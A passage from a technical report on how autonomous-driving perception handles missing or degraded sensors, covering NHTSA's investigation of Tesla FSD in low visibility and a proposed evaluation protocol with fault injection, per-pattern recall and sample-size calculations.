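| Motion sensor | emergency stop |

The car stays in normal mode after losing one of its two position sources, which is a weakness because it then has no backup. If the other source fails at top speed, the car has to make an emergency stop. A more cautious rule would slow the car down after the first loss.

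The flags catch only missing signals, so the software also checks for contradictory readings. It compares the Kistler speed with the wheel speeds and the car's overall speed estimate, and a large mismatch triggers an emergency stop. It also compares each sensor's readings with the values expected from its estimate of the car's state. A moderate difference triggers degradation mode, and an extreme one triggers an emergency stop if it involves the Kistler sensor or both position sources. If only the satellite position is far off, for instance because buildings reflected the signal, the car doesn't make an emergency stop, since the lidar position still fits.

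The car therefore slows down if the Kistler sensor sends no data but stops if it sends badly wrong values. This makes sense because wrong data can do more harm than missing data, as it did when Zoox's detector received late camera images.

The software ignores isolated spikes by requiring a reading to exceed its limit in a set share of the samples in a sliding window. Suppose the window holds ten samples and at least seven must exceed the limit. If harmless spikes affected 5% of samples independently, about one window in 12 million would trigger a false alarm. But the rule also delays the detection of real faults. At 100 samples a second, a fault would go unnoticed for at least 70 milliseconds, during which a car at 256 km/h travels five metres.

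When the three kinds of check disagree, the software chooses the most cautious mode. But an emergency stop has its own risks. The car's hardest braking was about three times the acceleration of gravity. Even if it could brake that hard all the way down from 256 km/h, it would need 86 metres to stop, and a car that holds its heading for that distance in a bend may leave the track. On a motorway, it might stop in a live lane.

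The rule shows clearly how to turn sensor failures into actions, but it is not evidence that such rules work well. Shan and colleagues leave the thresholds to be set for each vehicle and don't report how often the software missed a fault or raised a false alarm. The rule also doesn't cover the detection of other cars, so a lidar with mud covering one side could leave every flag at 1 if it still matched its map.

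### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. FSD therefore needs to warn the driver early enough for them to act.

In March 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an engineering analysis (EA26002) of FSD's degradation detection. NHTSA's opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD and nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured.

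In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system failed to recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla introduced the degradation detection system when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation based on four reported crashes, which became the engineering analysis 17 months later. At that point, the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

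According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had received it. It might not have prevented those three, because an earlier warning helps only if the driver responds in time. The analysis also suggests that the update would have made no difference to the other six.

The nine crashes are good evidence that camera impairment can go undetected in cars on public roads, but they don't show how often it happens. Most of the 3.2 million vehicles may never have had such a failure, and some of their owners may not use FSD at all. Crash reports also leave out cases where the system warned the driver correctly, and cases where it missed a degradation but no crash followed. The actual number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from searching uniformly for crashes with FSD engaged,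 and the agency is examining six more incidents that may be related.

The summaries also don't describe how Tesla scored FSD before releasing it. Tesla may have tested mostly in clear conditions and overestimated the system's performance in fog, as in the overstatement described earlier. Or it may have tested extensively in fog but misjudged how drivers would respond to the warnings. The published findings don't distinguish between these explanations.

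### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave for turning off the radar. He said that camera perception had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning that it added more error than information. He also said that people drive with their eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be the way to a general solution.

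The first argument is reasonable but incomplete. Every additional sensor can contradict the others, and if the software trusts the wrong one, the car may brake for a reflection or ignore a real obstacle. Zoox's tests with late images are an example of this harm, but they also show that better training can be an alternative to removing the sensor.

The comparison with human drivers is less convincing here, because a driver blinded by low sun usually notices and slows down. NHTSA suspects that FSD's degradation detection, which serves the same function, is failing.

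Removing radar also removes an independent check on the cameras. Fog that hides a car from one forward camera will usually hide it from the others, but Wei and colleagues rate radar highly in fog. With radar, the software could at least detect that the cameras had missed something. Jalopnik argues more directly that radar would detect obstacles beyond visual range. It would detect many of them, but its returns are too sparse to replace cameras that detect nothing.

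According to NHTSA's closing summary of the preliminary evaluation, Tesla also claimed on an April 2025 earnings call that a breakthrough in its cameras, called "direct photon-counting", eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has since asked for a technical description and test results. Even if the claim is correct, fog and dust are a different problem because they scatter or block light before it reaches the camera.

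Tesla's broadest argument is its crash record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports that Tesla counts one major collision (a crash in which an airbag deploys) per 5.1 to 5.7 million miles with FSD engaged, and estimates the US average at one per 699,000 miles or so. Manually driven Teslas with safety features such as automatic emergency braking are a fairer comparison. They have one major collision per 2.1 million miles or so, which reduces FSD's advantage from a factor of seven or more to about 2.4 to 2.7.

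These figures measure the car and its supervising driver together, on the roads and in the weather in which people choose to use FSD. Some crashes may also be missing because, according to a 2026 letter on Senator Markey's website, a car sends Tesla no data if the crash destroys its communication system.

An average over all driving would also hide a serious weakness in fog. If 1% of miles were in poor visibility and the crash rate there were ten times as high, the overall rate would rise by only 9%:

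$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 10 = 1.09$$

FSD could therefore be safer than manual driving on average and still have defective degradation detection.

### What NHTSA asks of Tesla

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, defines the alleged safety defect as a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately" when visibility is reduced. The definition covers conditions that the car can't clear by itself, such as fog, dust or strong light. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

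The definition implies that a system like FSD should recognise the impairment and respond to it. But the letter doesn't specify how many seconds of warning are appropriate, and it cites no rule that sets a minimum detection rate or requires testing with impaired cameras. Instead, NHTSA asks Tesla for its own figures in 24 numbered requests.

For two versions of the software that recognises poor visibility, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", NHTSA asks for the threshold and the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, missed degradations and cases where the software correctly raised no alarm. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the training and test data contained. Another request covers every update since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, including any resulting increase in missed detections.

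NHTSA asks how long FSD takes to recognise a visibility problem after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert the system switches itself off. It also asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. With those distances, anyone could use the formula above to calculate a safe speed for each condition.

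A warning can also fail because the driver doesn't notice it. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. This would make false alarms less annoying but could also make correct ones easier to miss. NHTSA wants to know why Tesla made the change and whether anyone tested its effect on drivers.

The agency also lists public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether they match what the system can do. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to take over when visibility is lost.

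Some of Tesla's answers could show how it evaluated the system before release. NHTSA asks for validation work in reduced visibility from before and after the switch to cameras alone, and for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system, but its contents are not public.

Even complete answers to NHTSA's questions would not be enough to calculate a crash rate for fog or glare. NHTSA asks for total mileage by month, vehicle model and driving mode, but not by visibility, so the number of miles driven in those conditions would still be missing.

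Tesla must answer NHTSA's requests fully and on time or risk penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The original deadline was 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved it to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about the individual crashes and "Radar Saves Us". The error counts for the two failsafe programs and the reasons for changing the alert were still due in August.

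As of early December 2026, Tesla does not appear to have published its answers or issued a recall over the alleged defect. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), an article about a crash in October, describes the investigation as ongoing. Tesla may well have answered in confidence. During the preliminary evaluation, it requested confidential treatment for one entire reply, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) confirms that no public version of that reply exists.

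An engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall, as Jalopnik notes. A recall could in theory make Tesla reactivate the radar in older cars, but cars built without radar would probably get another software update.

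## How should an evaluation account for missing inputs?

An evaluation that accounts for missing inputs scores a system at every scheduled moment, records which sensors were working each time, and reports accuracy separately for each combination of working sensors. Most of these steps have a precedent in driving research or medicine, but no published protocol appears to combine them. In the table, "synthesis" marks the parts proposed here.

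| Step | Reason | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Score every scheduled moment | objects are still there when the data are not | published in medicine; synthesis for lost sensor data |
| Log each sensor's state | without a log, nobody can tell the patterns apart | published; synthesis for the exact contents |
| Report the time share and recall of each pattern | an average hides rare but severe failures | scores by pattern published; measured shares are synthesis |
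| Label the objects that the sensors missed | recall needs a full list of real objects | deletion after labelling published; the combination of methods is synthesis |
| Replay recorded outages, then inject faults | many outages are too rare to wait for | injection published; replay and shared causes are synthesis |
| Score warnings and stops separately | a car that stops has not detected anything | published |
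| Report time to first detection and the longest blind interval | recall ignores the order of misses | published for tracking |

### Counting every scheduled moment

The first step follows the intention-to-treat analysis used in clinical trials. Researchers randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo, and some patients later stop taking their assigned treatment. The analysis still counts every patient in their original group. If the sickest patients stopped taking the drug, an analysis that left them out could make a useless drug appear to work.

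Research on diagnostic tests is a closer parallel, because some test results are unreadable. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014) reanalysed 26 studies of CT scans used to detect narrowed heart arteries. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the scan identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears.

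| Unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Counted as errors | 91.7% | 76.2% |

Counting unreadable scans as errors is called the intention-to-diagnose approach. Ma and colleagues argue against it. They simulated tests of known accuracy and made 10% of the results unreadable at random. Leaving these results out gave nearly correct sensitivity and specificity, while counting them as errors made both about 12% too low.

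The disagreement is about what to estimate. The higher sensitivity describes how accurate a readable scan is, provided that whether a scan is readable is unrelated to what it would have shown. The lower one describes the share of diseased patients who get a correct answer from the scan. The second kind of figure is the one that matters for a pedestrian in front of a car.

A perception system needs a slightly different rule, because a car without lidar may still detect objects with its cameras. The evaluator should score whatever output the planner would use at that moment, and count every object as missed only if there is no output. If the software reuses an old output, the evaluator compares it with the current labels, as in streaming evaluation.

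The complete-data score is still worth publishing next to the overall one. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends giving indeterminate results their own category in the results table. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* counts ChatGPT's inconclusive answers about 300 masses as errors, then repeats the analysis without those answers.

### What to log

An evaluation needs more detail than the on/off availability flags that Shan and colleagues use in their racing car. At each scheduled moment, the log should contain:

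- the timestamp of the frame that the detector used from each sensor
- the state of each sensor: current, late, partly blocked or missing
- the output that the planner received, and when it arrived
- any warning, slowdown or stop

The timestamps show how old each frame was and whether the software used the same one twice. The program that runs the detector should write the log, since *ros2probe* found that a separate recorder can lose different messages from the ones that program loses.

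A blocked lens can't be detected from timestamps. The evaluator also can't rely on the vehicle's degradation detection system, because data recorded during any blockage the system missed would be counted as complete. Someone has to check the images after the drive, or at least a random sample of them.

With the log, the evaluator can calculate recall for each pattern. If a share $q_k$ of all objects appears under pattern $k$, and recall under that pattern is $r_k$, overall recall is

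$$R = \sum_k q_k\, r_k$$

This extends the earlier overstatement formula from two groups of moments to many. Liao and colleagues weight their benchmark scores in a similar way, but they assume that failures are independent. With a log, an evaluator can instead measure each group's share of the moments.

The evaluation should also specify what the network receives when a sensor is missing. *RMMSS* (2025), a study of image segmentation with several modalities, tests its model both with the missing modality removed from the input and with it replaced by zeros. A network may respond differently to these two inputs, so the test should use the one that the vehicle's software would produce.

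### Labelling objects that the sensors missed

To measure recall during an outage, the evaluator needs to know which objects were present. If the labels come from the same sensors that failed, they omit any objects that went unrecorded, and the measured recall is too high. At least three methods avoid this problem, each with a different weakness.

The most direct method is to add a separate reference sensor that the tested system doesn't use, such as a second lidar on the roof with its own power supply and recorder. It can record the scene during a real outage. But it costs more, and fog or low sun may affect it at the same time as the tested sensors. Because it is mounted in a slightly different position, it can also detect a pedestrian who was hidden from all the tested sensors.

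Annotators can also use neighbouring frames. They label an object before and after the outage and draw a straight line between the two positions. If the object accelerates or brakes at a constant rate $a$ during a gap of $T$ seconds, the line is wrong by at most

$$\frac{a\,T^2}{8}$$

For a car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared, this error is 9 centimetres in a half-second gap, 38 centimetres in a one-second gap and 3.4 metres in a three-second gap. The last figure is larger than three of the four matching distances in nuScenes. This method therefore works for short gaps, but it misses any object that appears and disappears within a gap.

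The third method is to label complete recordings and then remove data from them. The labels are as good as the original recording allows, and the evaluator can test many outages on the same street. Possenti and colleagues built their fault-injection software this way. It records the random numbers used to damage each frame, so another team can recreate the damaged frame from the clean one. The weakness, as in the earlier fog example, is that such a test leaves out the effect of harder scenes.

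A sensible evaluation would do most of its testing by removing inputs after labelling, and use a reference sensor on a smaller sample of real outages to check whether the results carry over. Neighbouring frames could fill gaps of up to about a second.

### Replaying and injecting outages

An evaluator can replay logged outages on other recordings. For example, if a car lost its lidar for 1.2 seconds while two of its cameras delivered only every other image, the evaluator removes the corresponding frames from a complete, labelled recording. This keeps the real length of the outage and the way the sensors failed together. The recording should resemble the scene of the original outage, so that an outage from a crowded street isn't tested on an empty one.

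Some dangerous outages will be too rare to appear in the log, so the evaluator has to inject them. The lengths of the injected outages should come from the measured ones, and sensors that share a power supply, network switch or computer should fail together.

The software by Possenti and colleagues has 94 fault routines: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. The user can list every outage or choose a range of lengths and a target share of faulty frames. Simulated dirt keeps the same shape throughout an outage, so the blind spot doesn't move as it did in some earlier tests. Late data can be one, two, four or eight frames old, which is 0.1 to 0.8 seconds at ten frames a second. A failed camera repeats its last good image, while a failed lidar delivers an empty set of points.

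The software handles the cameras, lidar and radar independently. To simulate a shared cause, the user would have to write matching schedules for each.

Injected faults are artificial, and Possenti and colleagues acknowledge that they have not calibrated their severity levels against real damaged sensors. They recommend treating results as "sensitivity evidence" and not as safety figures. An evaluator can partly check how realistic the injected faults are by injecting one that also occurs often in the log and comparing recall during the injected and real versions. If recall is similar, the injected versions of rarer faults become more credible. If it isn't, the evaluator at least knows the size of the error for that one fault.

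### Faults in a running controller

*Robust Global–Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (Elgouhary and El-Wakeel, 2026) tested a controller in closed loop by injecting lidar faults while it drove a simulated racing car that had to overtake a slower one. Thirty times a second, the controller blended two commands, one that followed the racing line and one that steered towards free space.

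A separate program altered the lidar scans before they reached the controller. It added random errors with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres and delayed every scan by 200 milliseconds. It also dropped each scan with a probability of 30% and sent the last valid one again in its place. In some runs it also added false readings of an object 10 centimetres in front of the car.

Elgouhary and El-Wakeel then recorded whether the car passed, crashed, left the track, ran out of time or came too close. "Too close" meant less than 35 centimetres of clearance in front for three control steps in a row, so that one false reading wouldn't count. Without faults, the controller passed safely in all ten runs. A comparison controller, which checks possible paths against the latest scan, passed in nine and ran out of time in one. As false readings became more common, the first controller's rate of safe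 passes fell more slowly than the comparison controller's.

The set-up is a good model because it leaves the controller unchanged, damages only its input and scores the driving. But the results are weak evidence about dropped scans, because the 30% dropout always came together with the noise and the delay, so nobody can tell how much harm the dropout did by itself. Running all eight on/off combinations of the three faults would separate their effects. The scans also dropped out independently, so most outages lasted only one or two scans.

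Repeating the last scan is a useful test because the controller receives data that look valid. This controller stops the car if its inputs are older than a set limit. That check would detect a repeated scan only if the scan kept its original timestamp, and the paper doesn't specify whether it did. An evaluator should test repeated scans with the original timestamp and with a new one, since both faults can occur in real software.

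### Warnings and stops

Suppose a car recognises that its lidar has failed and stops safely, without detecting a pedestrian crossing in front of it. Counting this only as a missed pedestrian ignores the safe response. But if the stop counted as a success, a car that always stopped would get a perfect score. The evaluation therefore needs separate scores for detections and responses.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for software that watches a perception system and intervenes when it appears to be wrong. Let $S$ be a score for safety and $M$ a score for progress with the journey, both averaged over the test:

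$$\text{Safety gain} = S_{\text{with monitor}} - S_{\text{without}}$$

$$\text{Residual hazard} = S_{\text{perfect perception}} - S_{\text{with monitor}}$$

$$\text{Availability cost} = M_{\text{without}} - M_{\text{with monitor}}$$

In the simplest version, a moment scores 0 for safety if the detector makes a dangerous error and the monitor does nothing, and 1 otherwise. A needless intervention subtracts one point of progress. Suppose the detector makes dangerous errors at 20 of 1,000 moments, and the monitor intervenes at 15 of those and at 30 harmless moments. The safety gain is 0.015, the residual hazard is 0.005 and the availability cost is 0.030. The safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard without the monitor, which is 0.020 here.

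The safety gain can also be negative. If a false alarm makes the car stop in a live motorway lane, the safety score should fall. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes a practical way to obtain these numbers by running the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor and comparing the outcomes.

A warning can correctly identify a sensor problem but wrongly imply that the detector has failed. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a study of software that finds runways in aircraft camera images, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish unusual inputs from inputs on which the model fails. A model may handle some unusual images correctly and fail on ordinary ones. The evaluator should therefore compare the warnings with both the logged sensor state and the detector's actual errors.

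### Time to first detection and blind intervals

An evaluation should also measure how long a system misses objects, alongside recall. The nuScenes tracking test by Caesar and colleagues measures how long a system takes to first detect an object and the longest gap in the object's track afterwards. If the system never tracks an object, both measures equal the object's whole duration. Caesar and colleagues reason that many short breaks may be more acceptable than missing an object for several seconds.

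Both measures are averaged over all objects, so one very long gap among thousands of short ones may barely affect them. An evaluation for safety should also report the longest blind interval, the longest time that the system failed to detect an object in the car's path. It should report the length of the test too, because a longer test has more chances to produce a long interval.

*Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026), a protocol for tracking pedestrians, shows how performance changes during a gap in the detections. For a gap length $a$, it takes all gaps that last at least that long and calculates

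$$S(a) = \frac{\text{gaps in which the tracker still follows the person after time } a}{\text{all gaps lasting at least } a}$$

The tracker survives to $a$ if it keeps the same identity and an acceptable position at every evaluated time up to $a$. If there are 50 gaps of at least half a second and the tracker survives that long in 40, the score at half a second is 80%. If it survives one second in 6 of the 20 gaps that last that long, the score at one second is 30%. Applied to sensor outages, this measure would show how quickly a system's memory becomes useless, which the ModalPatch results don't show.

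### A sample report

A hypothetical car has the same twelve sensors as the nuScenes cars and drives for ten hours, with ten scheduled moments a second, or 360,000 in all. The evaluator's report on its perception system, System A, might contain this table.

| Availability pattern | Share of time | Share of objects | Separate outages | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.0% | 95.0% | – | 90% |
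| One camera blocked | 2.2% | 2.3% | 9 | 85% |
| Lidar missing | 1.0% | 1.5% | 300 | 0% |
| Lidar late | 0.5% | 0.7% | 900 | 50% |
| Lidar and all cameras missing | 0.3% | 0.5% | 120 | 0% |
| All scheduled moments | 100% | 100% | – | 87.8% |

The lidar fails more often in crowded streets, so its outages contain a larger share of the objects than of the driving time. The number of separate outages shows how much evidence each row contains. The camera was blocked for 13 minutes of driving, but on only nine occasions.

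System B runs on the same car as System A and has the same recall on complete data, but its developers trained it to handle missing or late sensor inputs. Without lidar, it keeps 67% of its recall, about the same as the share of mAP that Narayanan and colleagues report for MambaFusion. System A detects nothing without lidar, like most detectors that weren't prepared for losing it.

| Measure | System A | System B |
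|---|---|---|
| Recall, complete moments | 90% | 90% |
| Recall, all scheduled moments | 87.8% | 89.0% |
| Recall, incomplete moments | 46% | 70% |
| Recall, lidar missing | 0% | 60% |
| Recall, lidar late | 50% | 80% |
| Recall, lidar and all cameras missing | 0% | 20% |
| Time to first detection, slowest 5% of objects | 1.4 s or more | 0.6 s or more |
| Longest blind interval | 6.0 s | 3.0 s |
| Camera blockages with a timely warning | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
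| Unnecessary stops | 4 | 1 |

A complete-data evaluation would rate the two systems as equal. Even overall recall differs by only 1.2 percentage points, because incomplete moments contain 5% of the objects. The other rows show clear differences between the systems. At 50 km/h, the car travels 83 metres during System A's longest blind interval and 42 metres during System B's. Neither distance is acceptable if a pedestrian is in the way, so the report also shows that System B needs more work.

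System A did better on warnings about blocked cameras. With only nine blockages, a difference of two could easily be chance.

### How many encounters each pattern needs

Twelve sensors that can each be on or off give $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ patterns, before counting late or partly blocked sensors. Testing all of them is unrealistic, but few matter if failures are independent. There are 12 ways to lose one sensor and 66 ways to lose two, which makes 78 patterns. If each sensor is missing 0.5% of the time, as in the earlier example, three or more are missing together for about a tenth of a second per hour.

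Shared causes make this calculation unreliable, because one failed network switch can disable six cameras. The test list should therefore contain the 78 patterns plus one for every known shared cause, such as a failed switch or power supply, an overloaded computer, or fog.

Each pattern then needs enough evidence. Suppose the evaluator wants to show that the system misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians. If the true miss rate were 1%, the probability of $n$ independent encounters without a miss would be $0.99^n$. This falls below 5% when

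$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 299$$

About 300 encounters without a miss are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%. If there is one miss, 473 encounters are needed. An encounter is one pedestrian whom the system has to detect in time for the car to stop. Individual frames can't be counted as encounters, because 300 frames of the same pedestrian cover only 30 seconds and are far from independent.

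A system needs a true miss rate much lower than 1% to pass reliably. It would get through 299 encounters without a miss only 22% of the time if its true miss rate were 0.5%, and 74% of the time if it were 0.1%.

The same arithmetic applies to the simulated racing car. Ten safe runs out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%, so the difference between ten successes and nine is almost no evidence of a difference in safety.

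Waiting for real outages would take far too long. If the car meets 60 pedestrians an hour and one particular sensor is missing 0.5% of the time, about 0.3 encounters an hour happen during its outages, so collecting 300 would take 1,000 hours. Collecting 300 with two particular sensors missing at once would take about 200,000 hours if each is missing 0.5% of the time and they fail independently.

Injection makes it manageable to test 78 patterns at 299 encounters each. This takes 23,322 test runs, but the evaluator can reuse the same 299 labelled encounters and remove different sensors each time, so most of the work is computation. However, an unrepresentative set of encounters would distort all 78 results in the same direction. Some patterns will also pass by luck. If the true miss rate were exactly 1% under every pattern, about four of the 78 would be expected to pass.

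*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), an Intel paper, proposes a design that would need less testing. The car has two perception systems, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar, and either can drive the car safely alone. If each fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. Engineers can test each system separately, and by the rule above, each would need about 30,000 hours without a failure.

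This design handles a muddy lens better than a detector that needs every sensor. But the calculation depends heavily on the two systems failing independently. If just 1% of each system's failures came from a cause that disabled both, such as fog, the car would lose both about once in a million hours, which is 100 times the calculated rate. Testing the systems separately would never reveal this.

### Results from one vehicle

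Outage rates differ between vehicles. If a report gives the recall for each pattern of missing inputs, another operator can reuse those figures and weight them by how often each pattern occurs in its own vehicles.

Suppose a second operator's lidar is missing for 6% of objects instead of 1.5%, and correspondingly fewer objects appear when all inputs are present. Overall recall would be 83.8% for System A and 87.7% for System B. The difference between them would grow from 1.2 points to 3.9, although the detectors' test results are the same.

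Recall figures don't transfer perfectly from one car to another. A car with two lidars loses less recall when one fails, and a camera mounted lower gets dirtier. Reweighting is most reliable between cars with the same sensors in the same places.

### Misses that can cause harm

Weast also questions whether evaluators should count every miss, such as when a system identifies an object in 59 of 60 frames. He argues that a sensing failure matters only if it could lead to a safety incident. He gives the example of an object 50 metres off the side of the road, which the car can safely miss because detecting it wouldn't have changed how the car acted.

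Missing a single frame is a minor failure. At 60 frames a second, a car at 50 km/h travels 23 centimetres during one frame. But a system that misses a sixtieth of its frames over an hour has missed a minute's worth, and if they were consecutive, the car drove for that minute without input. Both cases can be reported as "59 of 60", but the longest interval without input distinguishes them.

An evaluation can also give more weight to dangerous misses. Let $w_i$ be 1 if the car would have to react to object $i$ within the next few seconds and 0 otherwise, and let $d_i$ be 1 if the system detects it. Safety-weighted recall is

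$$R_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Weighting recall by safety can make a system look better or worse. Suppose that a system misses five of 100 objects, and that the car would have to react to ten of them. Ordinary recall is 95% whichever five it misses. Safety-weighted recall is 100% if the missed objects are all parked cars in side streets, but 50% if they are all among the ten that require a reaction.

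To choose the weights, the evaluator needs a model of safe driving. Weast favours Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for the distance a car should keep from others. This distance depends on assumed values for how hard other drivers will brake and how quickly the car responds. Changing these values can change whether a miss counts as harmless or dangerous, so the report should list them.

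The model also needs the position and speed of other road users. The evaluator has these from the labels, but the car doesn't have them during an outage, so it can't determine whether an undetected pedestrian is too far away to matter.

Weast is less convincing on false detections. He writes that needless braking won't cause a crash if other drivers keep a safe distance, but he notes in the same paper that human drivers often follow too closely. Safety weighting should also cover false detections, with a high weight for those that make the car brake hard in traffic.

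A simulator can test harm more directly than weights can. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents a framework that injects errors into what the driving software perceives and measures how they affect safety. An evaluator could delete a pedestrian from the list of detected objects for one, ten, and then thirty frames, and record how many missing frames it takes before the car hits the pedestrian. The result would depend on the planner and the scenarios. A system that never hits anyone in light traffic may do so on a crowded street, so the report should still include the unweighted recall for each pattern.
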